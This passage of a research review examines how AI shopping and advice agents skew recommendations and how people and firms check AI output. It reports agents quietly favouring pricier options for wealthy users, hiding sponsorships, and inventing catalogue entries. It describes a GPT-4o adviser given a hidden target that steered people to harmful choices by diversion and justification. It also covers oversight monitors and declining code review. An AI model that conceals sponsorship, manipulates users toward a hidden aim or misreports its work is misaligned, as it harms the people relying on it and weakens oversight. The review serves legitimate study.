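| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5 nano | $13 | $56 |

Eight of the 13 models favoured more expensive options for wealthier users in every type of purchase that produced usable results. Most of the gap came from showing wealthy users more expensive options, rather than showing poorer users cheaper ones. Wealthy users saw flights that cost $85 more than those shown by an agent that knew nothing about the user, while poorer users saw flights that cost $51 less. For insurance, the figures were $172 more and $14 less.

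The wealthy users' more expensive flights were not necessarily worse recommendations, because they were more often direct or in a better cabin, which some people would want. Priyanshu and colleagues therefore also had users ask for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash then recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. With GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to about $20. These prices are averages of the five flights listed, so even an agent that followed this instruction would have averaged more than the single cheapest fare of $91. But the gap should have been zero, because the five cheapest flights are the same for every user.

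Asking for a flight under $200 nearly closed the gap for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The limit itself explains part of this, because fares between $91 and $200 can differ by at most $109. But a number also leaves the agent less to interpret than the word "cheapest", which it may read as cheap for someone of the user's means. The study did not test explicitly telling the agent to ignore the user's wealth.

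Withholding information narrowed the gap only when the right information was withheld. Blocking the financial part of the profile reduced the gap for flights to between −$11 and $17, but blocking employment raised GPT-5.5's insurance gap from $122 to $171 a month. Agents could also infer the user's wealth from her emails alone. Claude Opus 4.8's gap on flights was $59 when it could read all ten emails and $248 when it could open only two. The agents could see all ten subject lines, and the researchers suggest that those limited to two emails chose the financial ones and so saw nothing else to offset the financial details.

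This looks like a learned bias, because no sponsor was involved and nobody had asked the agents to fit prices to the user's means. The study does not show where in training the bias arises. It is not inevitable, since GPT-5 nano looked up the user's finances in 87 per cent of trials and made little use of them. Some Gemini models also made plain errors, inventing catalogue entries so often that the researchers discarded five of the 39 combinations of model and purchase.

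Users would detect an invented flight much more easily than an expensive one. They would discover the invention when they tried to book the flight, whereas an expensive flight exists and the agent states its price correctly. The agents seldom mentioned that they had weighed anything against cost, even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. That user could check the list against a price-comparison site. If she had simply asked for a flight, no single list would look wrong, and she would have to repeat the request without her personal data to see the difference.

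All the users were fictional consumers, either very rich or very poor, and each made one request with no follow-up. It is unclear whether agents treat companies the same way. If they do, an agent that can read the finance chief's accounts might show her more expensive suppliers after a good year.

### Sponsored recommendations

A company that runs an assistant can explicitly tell it to favour certain sellers. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a travel site's booking assistant, whose instructions encouraged but did not require it to prioritise sponsoring airlines. It could recommend either of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, the rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and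 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Here too, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64 per cent) than to those who did not (49 per cent). *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and examined the effect of wealth more closely in an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the site's commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed the recommendation rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 78 points. The model did not weigh the site's profit against the user's loss in any consistent way. The sponsor's interest led it to recommend the flight, but how often it did so depended on a learned tendency to judge what the user could afford.

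In a second test by Wu and colleagues, the user had already asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Most models still often brought up the sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65 per cent of cases on average, and left out the sponsored flight's price in 21 per cent. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers in any of the replies, so checking those details would not have revealed the omissions. The user in this test at least knew of the flight she wanted, while the user in the first test could not tell from a bare recommendation that a similar flight cost half as much.

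The exact rates may be unreliable because the researchers used another AI model to classify the replies. Maier and colleagues had three different models judge the same 1,000 replies from ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The share that recommended the sponsored flight was 47, 65 or 71 per cent, depending on the judge, and the share that hid the sponsorship ranged from 5 to 34 per cent. An early version of their set-up put concealment at only 3 per cent of the cases in which a model raised the alternative, because the judge had access to the model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the user. The general finding still holds, since even the strictest judge counted sponsored recommendations in nearly half of the replies, but a concealment rate from a single judge deserves more caution.

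Users could avoid most sponsored recommendations if they knew what to ask. When the request told the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent for the ten open-weight models, and from 53 per cent to zero for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The paper's title attributes this drop to the table, but the request also included a rule for choosing. A request with such a rule and no table cut the rate to 2.4 per cent for the open-weight models and 6.5 per cent for the other two, so the rule probably accounts for most of the drop.

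Instructions from the company had less effect. Telling GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest lowered its rate from 45 to 26 per cent. In the original experiments, the same kind of instruction made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recommend sponsored flights more often in almost every case, sometimes more than 90 per cent of the time, but Wu and colleagues do not establish why.

The user's remedy also relied on the user's message already listing both flights, so a table of every flight was complete. In the supplier search, an agent could pick three suppliers out of 200 and present only those three in a neutral table. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose from a catalogue of 200 flights, it still favoured more expensive ones for wealthy users who had asked for the cheapest. The experiments used different models and set-ups, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a rule for choosing is less useful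 when the agent also decides which options the rule applies to.

Comparing options does not protect some users. Maier and colleagues had users describe serious money problems to an assistant instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer short loans at very high cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o named such a lender or loan in all 200 replies, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. These are keyword counts, so they include any reply that mentioned a lender to warn against it. The researchers read 30 replies and put the overcount below 2 per cent, but 30 replies are too few to establish so low a figure. In Wu and colleagues' version, GPT-5.1 recommended the loans 71 per cent of the time. The borrower can see the lender's name, but she would also need to know that better options exist, and people in distress are badly placed to look for them.

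*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that none of these tests measures how much users lose. It cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, in which conversation with a persuasive AI led many more of them to choose sponsored e-books than ordinary search placement did. However, when they could keep the book or take a dollar instead, the persuaded group did not value their books significantly less. Paying double for a similar flight is a loss by almost any standard, but suppliers differ in many ways, so a sponsored choice of supplier could turn out well, which would make the sponsorship even harder to notice.

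### Sellers who steer the agent

An agent's choices can also serve the interests of someone other than the vendor or the company that runs the assistant. Sellers design web pages to influence human visitors, and agents now read the same pages. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested how six leading models from three providers responded to nudges, which are page features that push visitors towards one option without removing the others. Some nudges work on quick, automatic reactions, while others prompt the visitor to reflect. The models operated websites through the screen, as a person would, and were highly susceptible to nudges.

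Letting the models reason for longer did not remove the effect, but it changed which kind of nudge worked best. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that reasoning made models recommend the sponsored flight to well-off users about 17 percentage points more often, and to poorer users, if anything, less often. Paying for a slower, more deliberate agent therefore does not necessarily get a buyer one that is harder to steer.

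A supplier with a well-designed page might in this way move up the agent's ranking without paying anyone. The supplier would benefit from a bias the agent had learned. The finance chief would see a recommendation supported by true facts about the firm. To suspect the page, she would have to visit it herself and notice what had influenced the agent, which might not be something that would influence a person.

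### What summaries leave out

Even an agent with nothing to sell can mislead when it summarises its sources. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models often dropped details that limited a conclusion, so the summary claimed more than the study had shown. For example, a summary might say that a drug works when the study had tested it only in 40 adults under 50.

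The odds of containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for summaries written by people (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The paper describes this as nearly five times more likely, but an odds ratio overstates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 10 per cent of the human summaries overgeneralised, 35 per cent of the models' would, or three and a half times as many. If 40 per cent of the human summaries did, 76 per cent of the models' would, which is less than twice as many. Either difference would matter to someone who relied on the summaries.

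The newer models in the test, including ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to do worse than older ones. Vendors have since replaced these models, so the figure may no longer hold, but the trend gives reason to doubt that the problem will disappear as models improve. The researchers suggest testing models specifically for this fault and using a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words.

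The models' consistent lean towards broad claims is a learned bias, because carelessness would have made some conclusions too narrow and others too broad. It is not obvious that any vendor profits directly from this bias, but customers who prefer confident summaries could reward it unintentionally.

In the supplier search, suppose a trade association surveyed 15 of one firm's customers, all in Germany and all buying standard boxes, and found its deliveries punctual. The agent writes that customers find the firm punctual. The finance chief needs printed boxes delivered to Spain, but nothing in the agent's sentence would prompt her to ask who the customers were, and rereading the summary would not help. She could find out in a minute by reading the survey, if the agent gave her a link to it and she had some reason to check that claim rather than the thirty others on the page.

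## Experiments on how far people check AI advice

A slanted or mistaken recommendation does harm only if someone acts on it. Researchers have tested how often people do by giving some participants AI advice whose quality or purpose the researchers knew, and comparing their decisions with those of participants who received different advice or none.

Following wrong advice can be rational deference. Suppose the finance chief judges correctly in 72 per cent of cases on her own and the agent does so in 85 per cent. If she cannot tell which recommendations are wrong, she does best to follow them all, including the 15 per cent that are wrong. She has failed to check, however, when she follows wrong advice more than the agent's error rate warrants, for example by ignoring a warning sign that she could have read in a few seconds. A single decision can look the same either way, so to tell the two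 apart an experimenter needs to know the right answer, how well people do without help and how well the AI does alone.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An experiment in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is a major source of the claim that good AI makes people careless. It tested Athey and colleagues' prediction that effort would fall. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a post that required mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested the applicants' mathematics, so he knew which decisions were right. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and up to $20 more for accuracy.

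Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to a perfect AI, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, or no AI. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was. On the first 12 applications, recruiters learned after each decision whether they had been right. The table covers the remaining 32 applications and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. Its figures for the groups with AI are the averages for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimated effects.

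| AI | Recruiters' correct decisions | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs were less accurate than those with the worse one. Their shares of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, though, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The evidence is stronger on a second measure, which gives more credit for being right with confidence. Recruiters with the worse AI scored about 7.4 out of 10 and those with the better one about 7.2, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

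The clearest difference was in the time recruiters spent on each application. The 75 per cent AI made recruiters spend 50 per cent longer than those with no AI, while recruiters with the 85 per cent AI spent about as long as those with no AI. "Falling asleep" is therefore a slightly misleading description, since the better AI did not measurably reduce the time people spent below its normal level.

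Recruiters with the better AI rejected about a quarter of its recommendations and scored two points higher than the group without AI, though that gap could be due to chance. Popular accounts go further than these results support. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in a passage that Big Think also carried, says these recruiters "blindly followed" the AI and made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI.

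Collins (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Human-AI collaboration*. Recruiters would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the better AI. Their interventions reduced this to 74 per cent. According to the table, they overrode the AI on about 26 of every 100 applications. To end up with 74 correct decisions, they must have corrected about 8 of its 15 errors and overturned about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. This split is rough because it treats regression estimates as counts. The same calculation for the worse AI implies that recruiters caught 24 of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe. The net loss of about 11 correct decisions does not depend on the split.

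By the test above, these recruiters mostly erred by deferring too little. Of every 100 recommendations from the 85 per cent AI, 15 were wrong, and the recruiters followed about 7 of those. Unless they could pick out the errors, they would have done better to follow all 100. Suppose a recruiter's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. In every 100 cases, the 85 per cent AI would be right and she would be wrong in about 24, and the reverse would be true in about 11, so she should override it only when she is unusually sure. With the 75 per cent AI the figures are 21 and 18, so she has much more to gain from a second look. The extra ten seconds that recruiters spent on the worse AI may therefore have been a sensible response to its quality.

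Experience did not reliably help. Recruiters who described themselves as experienced did better than the rest without AI (73 per cent against 70) but worse with the perfect AI (84 per cent against 87). That AI made practically no mistakes, so nearly all of their errors came from overriding correct advice. Dell'Acqua had told everyone who was given this AI that it was right in more than 99 per cent of cases.

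Aghion and Tirole suggested that counting overrides is a poor way to measure control, and this result is another reason not to do it. A finance chief who overruled her agent 26 times in 100 would appear to be in firm control, but if only 8 of those overrides improved the decision, most of them would reflect confidence rather than knowledge.

Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as percentage. One said the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other said it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Recruiters may have responded to this wording. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a repeat of the experiment, but is more optimistic that the difference in time will remain.

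### Advisers with a hidden aim

Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the advice, but no version of his AI was meant to make recruiters choose badly. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the AI's goal in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They asked 233 people to imagine a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or a personal problem, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each case came with four options, one good and three harmful. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that cost more than the stated budget, and one with a low initial price but a subscription that would exceed the budget over time.

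Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI for at least ten turns. The AI had three versions, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral version was instructed to help the user. The second had a hidden target. It earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options and nothing for the good one. The third had the same target and a list of psychological tactics.

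| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden target | Hidden target and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Purchases: found the AI helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |

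The paper's abstract gives different figures for the first row, 35.8 per cent for the neutral version and 62.3 per cent for the second. These would reduce the effect of the hidden target from 33 points to about 27, which is still large. The table also shows that, on purchases, the neutral version moved people to a harmful option nearly as often as to the best one, or more often if the abstract is right.

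Few of these participants could have discounted the advice for its slant, the way readers do in models of biased advice. Only 13 per cent of those who discussed purchases with the second version, about five people, mentioned signs of a hidden motive. The researchers did not ask directly, so more may have had suspicions. Compared with the plainer instruction in the second version, the tactics in the third made people more likely to notice a hidden motive but no more likely to give in.

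Participants may have failed to check the advice, or they may have reasonably trusted an assistant they expected to be honest. The test for distinguishing the two is hard to apply exactly because participants did not know the AI's error rate. But checking took little effort, since all four options and the budget were on the screen, and a buyer could see without asking anyone that one product cost too much. The third version also rarely invented facts and mostly changed what people paid attention to. Sabour and colleagues classified 3.9 per cent of its replies about purchases as fabrication, compared with 23.1 per cent as diversion and 15.8 per cent as justification.

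Participants spent no real money, and those who knew the products didn't exist had little reason to read the small print. A buyer spending her own money would probably check more carefully, and she could also end the conversation before the tenth turn.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hidden aims matter more if AI systems are good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several recent models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Its four experiments covered 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

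The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did, and 8.2 points more than a sample of ordinary people did.

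Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They still trailed by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write about 55 words per message instead of 294 and take a minute and a half to reply.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage came from the volume of information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Slowing the AI also changed its message length and pace, so the experiment cannot prove that the claims themselves caused the advantage.

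Policy opinions have no right answer, so a change of mind in this study might be an error or an improvement. The individual claims are a better test of whether people check what they are told, and participants did badly on it. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

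The time that checking takes helps explain this. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, but spending two minutes on each of 37 claims would take 74. The finance chief has the same problem when an agent answers her one question about a supplier with a dozen facts, and she may reasonably take the number of facts as a sign that the case is strong.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

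Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This is reassuring for political opinions, at least if people do not have such conversations every week. It is less reassuring for a buyer, who may sign a three-year contract on the afternoon of the conversation.

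### What explanations and confidence scores add

A common proposal is to have the AI explain its recommendation or report how sure it is. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, conclude from earlier research that neither has reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. They present a framework for organising scientific work rather than a new experiment, and they give no effect sizes. The results above suggest some reasons why neither approach has reliably helped.

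An explanation helps someone catch errors only if it looks different when the recommendation is wrong. Sabour and colleagues' agents could give plausible reasons for a bad product, and "justification" was one of the tactics they used most on purchases. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. A longer explanation could therefore make the finance chief more likely to agree with both right and wrong recommendations, which would leave her over-reliance unchanged or increase it.

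Confidence scores have a similar weakness. Suppose that 15 of an agent's 100 recommendations are wrong and that the finance chief has time to check 30. If the agent reports low confidence in 30 cases and 12 of the errors are among them, she can find most of the errors by checking those. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 30 she checks will contain only four or five. If nearly all the scores are high, she can learn from them how good the agent is on average but not which recommendations to check.

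Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew that their AI was 85 per cent accurate and that its mistakes tended to come on close calls, but the screen didn't show which applications those were. Knowing the average accuracy should have been enough to make them defer to the AI more than they did. Collins regards their result as typical of a long line of research on statistical prediction, in which a person with a good algorithm does better than the person alone but worse than the algorithm alone.

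### When a narrower choice helped

One large experiment broke this pattern by not letting participants ignore the AI. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game in which a fire spreads across a map of 100 forest tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

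An AI rated every burning tile, and the system let the player choose only from tiles rated close to the best. The rest appeared faded and did not respond to clicks. A number between 0 and 1 set how close a rating had to be. At 0 the player could in effect choose only the tile the AI rated highest, and at 1 every burning tile was available. The researchers tried dozens of values, with about 400 games for each.

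The best results came at around 0.1, where players usually had a few tiles to choose from. They lost 29.65 per cent fewer tiles to the fire than people who played without restrictions, and 2.31 per cent fewer than the AI playing alone. If unrestricted players lost 50 tiles, for example, restricted players would lose about 35 and the AI about 36. The gain over the AI is small but statistically significant (p = 0.01), and it may be slightly overstated because the researchers picked the best value after seeing the results. Nearly all of the improvement over unaided play came from having the AI, a much better player, rule out bad moves.

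The recruiters could override a good adviser, and they made about 11 fewer correct decisions in 100 by doing so. The players could not make that mistake, and they didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, because any tile they could click was a reasonable choice. They chose only between moves that the AI rated almost equally, and their judgement helped a little.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, by contrast, the proposer can take nearly everything by controlling the options. Three features of the game explain the difference.

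The first is that the AI's aim was known. The researchers trained it to save as many tiles as possible, which was also the players' goal, so congruence was close to complete. Had they trained it to protect one corner of the forest, the same faded tiles would have forced players to let the rest burn. Restricting people's choices helps the AI achieve its aim, whatever that aim is, and the finance chief does not know whether a commission or a learned preference for large firms influenced her agent's ranking.

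Straitouri and colleagues had also tested the system before anyone relied on it. The AI trained on 150,000 simulated games and then played 200 new ones against simpler strategies. A supplier search has no simulator of this kind, and an agent's record on other companies' purchases may be a poor guide to how it will handle hers.

Finally, the researchers could measure the result within minutes, so they could find the right width for the option set. At 40 purchases a year, the finance chief would need ten years to collect 400 results for a single width. An agent that shows her three firms out of 200 has also chosen a width, but probably nobody has tested whether three is better than ten.

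The players had another advantage over her because they could see the tiles the AI had excluded, which were faded. If the AI had kept excluding a tile that was obviously about to set fire to its neighbours, they could at least have noticed and complained. Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy and recommend trials on real tasks.

### Decisions without an answer key

Researchers can score people's decisions only if they know the right answer, which limits what experiments can reveal. Dell'Acqua told recruiters to consider only mathematical ability, because that was what the survey measured. A recruiter who knew that an applicant had been dismissed for fraud would have had to ignore it. The finance chief is valuable partly because she knows things the agent doesn't, such as that her warehouse has a low gate. An experiment that excludes such knowledge will tend to make human overrides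 look worse than they would be at work.

The recruiters also learned immediately whether their first 12 decisions were right, while the finance chief may wait two years for such feedback. If people in the laboratory misjudge an AI even after prompt and accurate feedback, people at work could misjudge it more, trusting it either too much or too little.

These studies barely test whether people notice a missing option. Sabour and colleagues' participants saw all four options before the AI wrote anything, and each recruiter received every application in the packet. Researchers could test omissions by removing the best option from a known set and recording how many people ask for more options. Such a test would be closer to the supplier search than anything described here.

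The participants also faced no blame from an employer, which in McLaughlin and Spiess's model discourages people from departing from a recommendation. A recruiter who risked part of a $20 bonus had much less to fear from an override than a manager who is responsible for a contract. People in a company might therefore be less ready to overrule the AI, as Collins would prefer, but they might also make fewer of the correct overrides, which were 8 in every 100.

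Laboratory experiments can also understate how much control people have. Zheng and colleagues argue that human approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence, request further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. The recruiters could open each section of an application and reject the AI's advice, but they could not telephone a former employer or set the applicant a test. The finance chief can make equivalent checks on any supplier she doubts. A one-hour session cannot show whether she will still make them after three years of recommendations that seemed to turn out well.

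## Observation of workplaces and deployed systems

Unlike laboratory sessions, workplace records can cover years of real decisions, but they seldom show which decisions were right. They usually show the approval rate, the share of proposals that someone accepted, but a high rate does not necessarily mean that the proposals were good.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Suppose the finance chief approves 96 per cent of her agent's recommendations. That figure depends on three others:

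a = gp + (1 − g)f,

where a is her approval rate, g is the share of recommendations that are good, p is the share of good ones she approves and f is the share of bad ones she approves. Her company knows only a.

If a principal approves 96 of every 100 recommendations from an AI agent, and she approves 99 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones, then about 97 per cent of the recommendations are good. If she instead approves 90 per cent of the bad ones, only about 67 per cent are good, and about 30 of the 96 she approves are bad. If she approves good and bad recommendations equally often, her approval rate contains no information about the agent.

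### A company that doubled its output

Most usage data comes from software development. Developers' tools record every step, and software accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A developer proposes a change to shared code by opening a pull request. A colleague normally reviews the change, and if it passes, someone merges it. The review and merge are a form of ratification.

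*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of the increase linked to developers' own use of AI is smaller, at 1.46 times, because other things also changed across the company.

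| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company as a whole handled 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. If we apply the shares in the table, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number that received a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, but this was a much smaller share of the total.

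He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that nobody merged rose from 9 to 15 per cent. That could mean that reviewers became stricter or developers abandoned more drafts. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.

These rates could be flat because review was sound. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more comments than the same developer's other work in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge. Developers were also no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two, which is evidence against a large increase in faulty code.

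The rates could also be flat because review no longer separated good changes from bad ones. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. He and colleagues think the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become lenient or automated. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully or only glanced at it, and the records don't show which.

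Reverts are better evidence than merges because they happen after the code is in use. A crash will prompt a revert even if nobody read the code beforehand. A design that makes the software harder to change next year probably won't, and people who read less code will find fewer such faults. The data gives good reason to doubt a sudden fall in quality, but it doesn't show whether the human reviewers could still have caught one, or whether the AI reviewers caught what people missed.

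The company did not speed up careful human review. Before the rush, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times fell mainly because more work bypassed this review. He and colleagues call the company an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its doubling of output may not be typical.

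### What a merge measures elsewhere

Open-source projects, whose code and discussions are public, show a similar decline in comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared merged pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects in early 2024 and from October 2025 to June 2026. Another person formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no detected sign of AI use in both periods, but reviewers' comments on them per thousand lines of code fell to 46 per cent of the earlier rate. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the figure was 36 per cent of that earlier rate.

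Tracking only the share of work reviewed would not have revealed this change. The typical regular contributor was submitting about 2.8 times as much code, so if reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, comments relative to the amount of code would have fallen to about 35 per cent of their earlier level. Longer code does not always need more comments, and Bodkin and colleagues treat the decline as a hint of reduced attention rather than proof. They add that stable figures would not have shown good understanding either.

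Other studies suggest that a merge often depends on things other than the change itself. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to the outcome. Relying on a colleague's record can be sensible, but the approval then reflects her reputation more than her latest proposal. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that a person and an AI produced together closed without any explicit review. Those from people who did not own the code passed faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

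A low merge rate is also hard to interpret. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (November 2026) uses merging as a proxy for quality. The merge rate for bot-written pull requests that GitHub's Copilot had reviewed was 21.5 per cent lower than for pull requests it had not reviewed. The bots may have written worse code, as the study suggests, but maintainers may also have distrusted bots or left their submissions until last.

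However, other evidence looks more like engaged review than rubber-stamping. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that, on average, projects merged pull requests from all five agents it studied faster than human ones, but that pull requests from four of the five also drew more comments. The exception was OpenAI's Codex, whose pull requests were merged fastest and with the fewest comments. Developers may have given Codex simpler tasks, or reviewers may have trusted it more. The merge times are consistent with both explanations.

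### AI-led research at Anthropic

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of its own research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

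Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand what she approves. A researcher who could have done the work herself and one who could not follow it would both count as supervisors. The index therefore measures how the work is divided between people and AI, and a rise from 1 to 26 per cent is compatible with either good supervision or no real supervision.

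The ratings are also uncertain because Anthropic's own models produced them. The models rated internal records such as Slack messages, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A model might overrate Claude's share, for example, if employees recorded what Claude did but not the thinking that preceded the request. A consistent error would affect the estimated trend less than the estimated level, unless employees also changed what they recorded.

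Anthropic also published figures on oversight. An automated monitor checks every action that its research agents propose, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Mint. The low rate could mean that the agents almost never attempted anything harmful, or that the monitor missed most of the harmful actions they attempted. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a person. Someone would have to read a random sample of the rest to judge whether the 50 were the ones that most needed human review.

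Outsiders have found Anthropic's evidence hard to assess. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report in May that relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

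In November 2026, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had extensive access to the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Readers are in somewhat the same position as the finance chief with her one-page summary, except that METR told them what kinds of evidence were missing.

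### How often users step in

Anthropic has also studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, its own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were giving the agent more autonomy and getting better results. The figures come from The Greek Courier's copy of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

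The rising success rate makes this evidence stronger than an approval rate alone. But interventions fell by 39 per cent, and whether users caught a larger or smaller share of errors depends on how far the number of errors fell. Suppose every intervention corrected one error, and users at first caught 90 per cent of 6 errors per session. If errors fell to 3.5 per session, users later caught 94 per cent of them. If errors fell only to 5, users caught 66 per cent. Users also interrupt because they have changed their minds or want to add information, so even a count of errors would not fully show how well they catch them.

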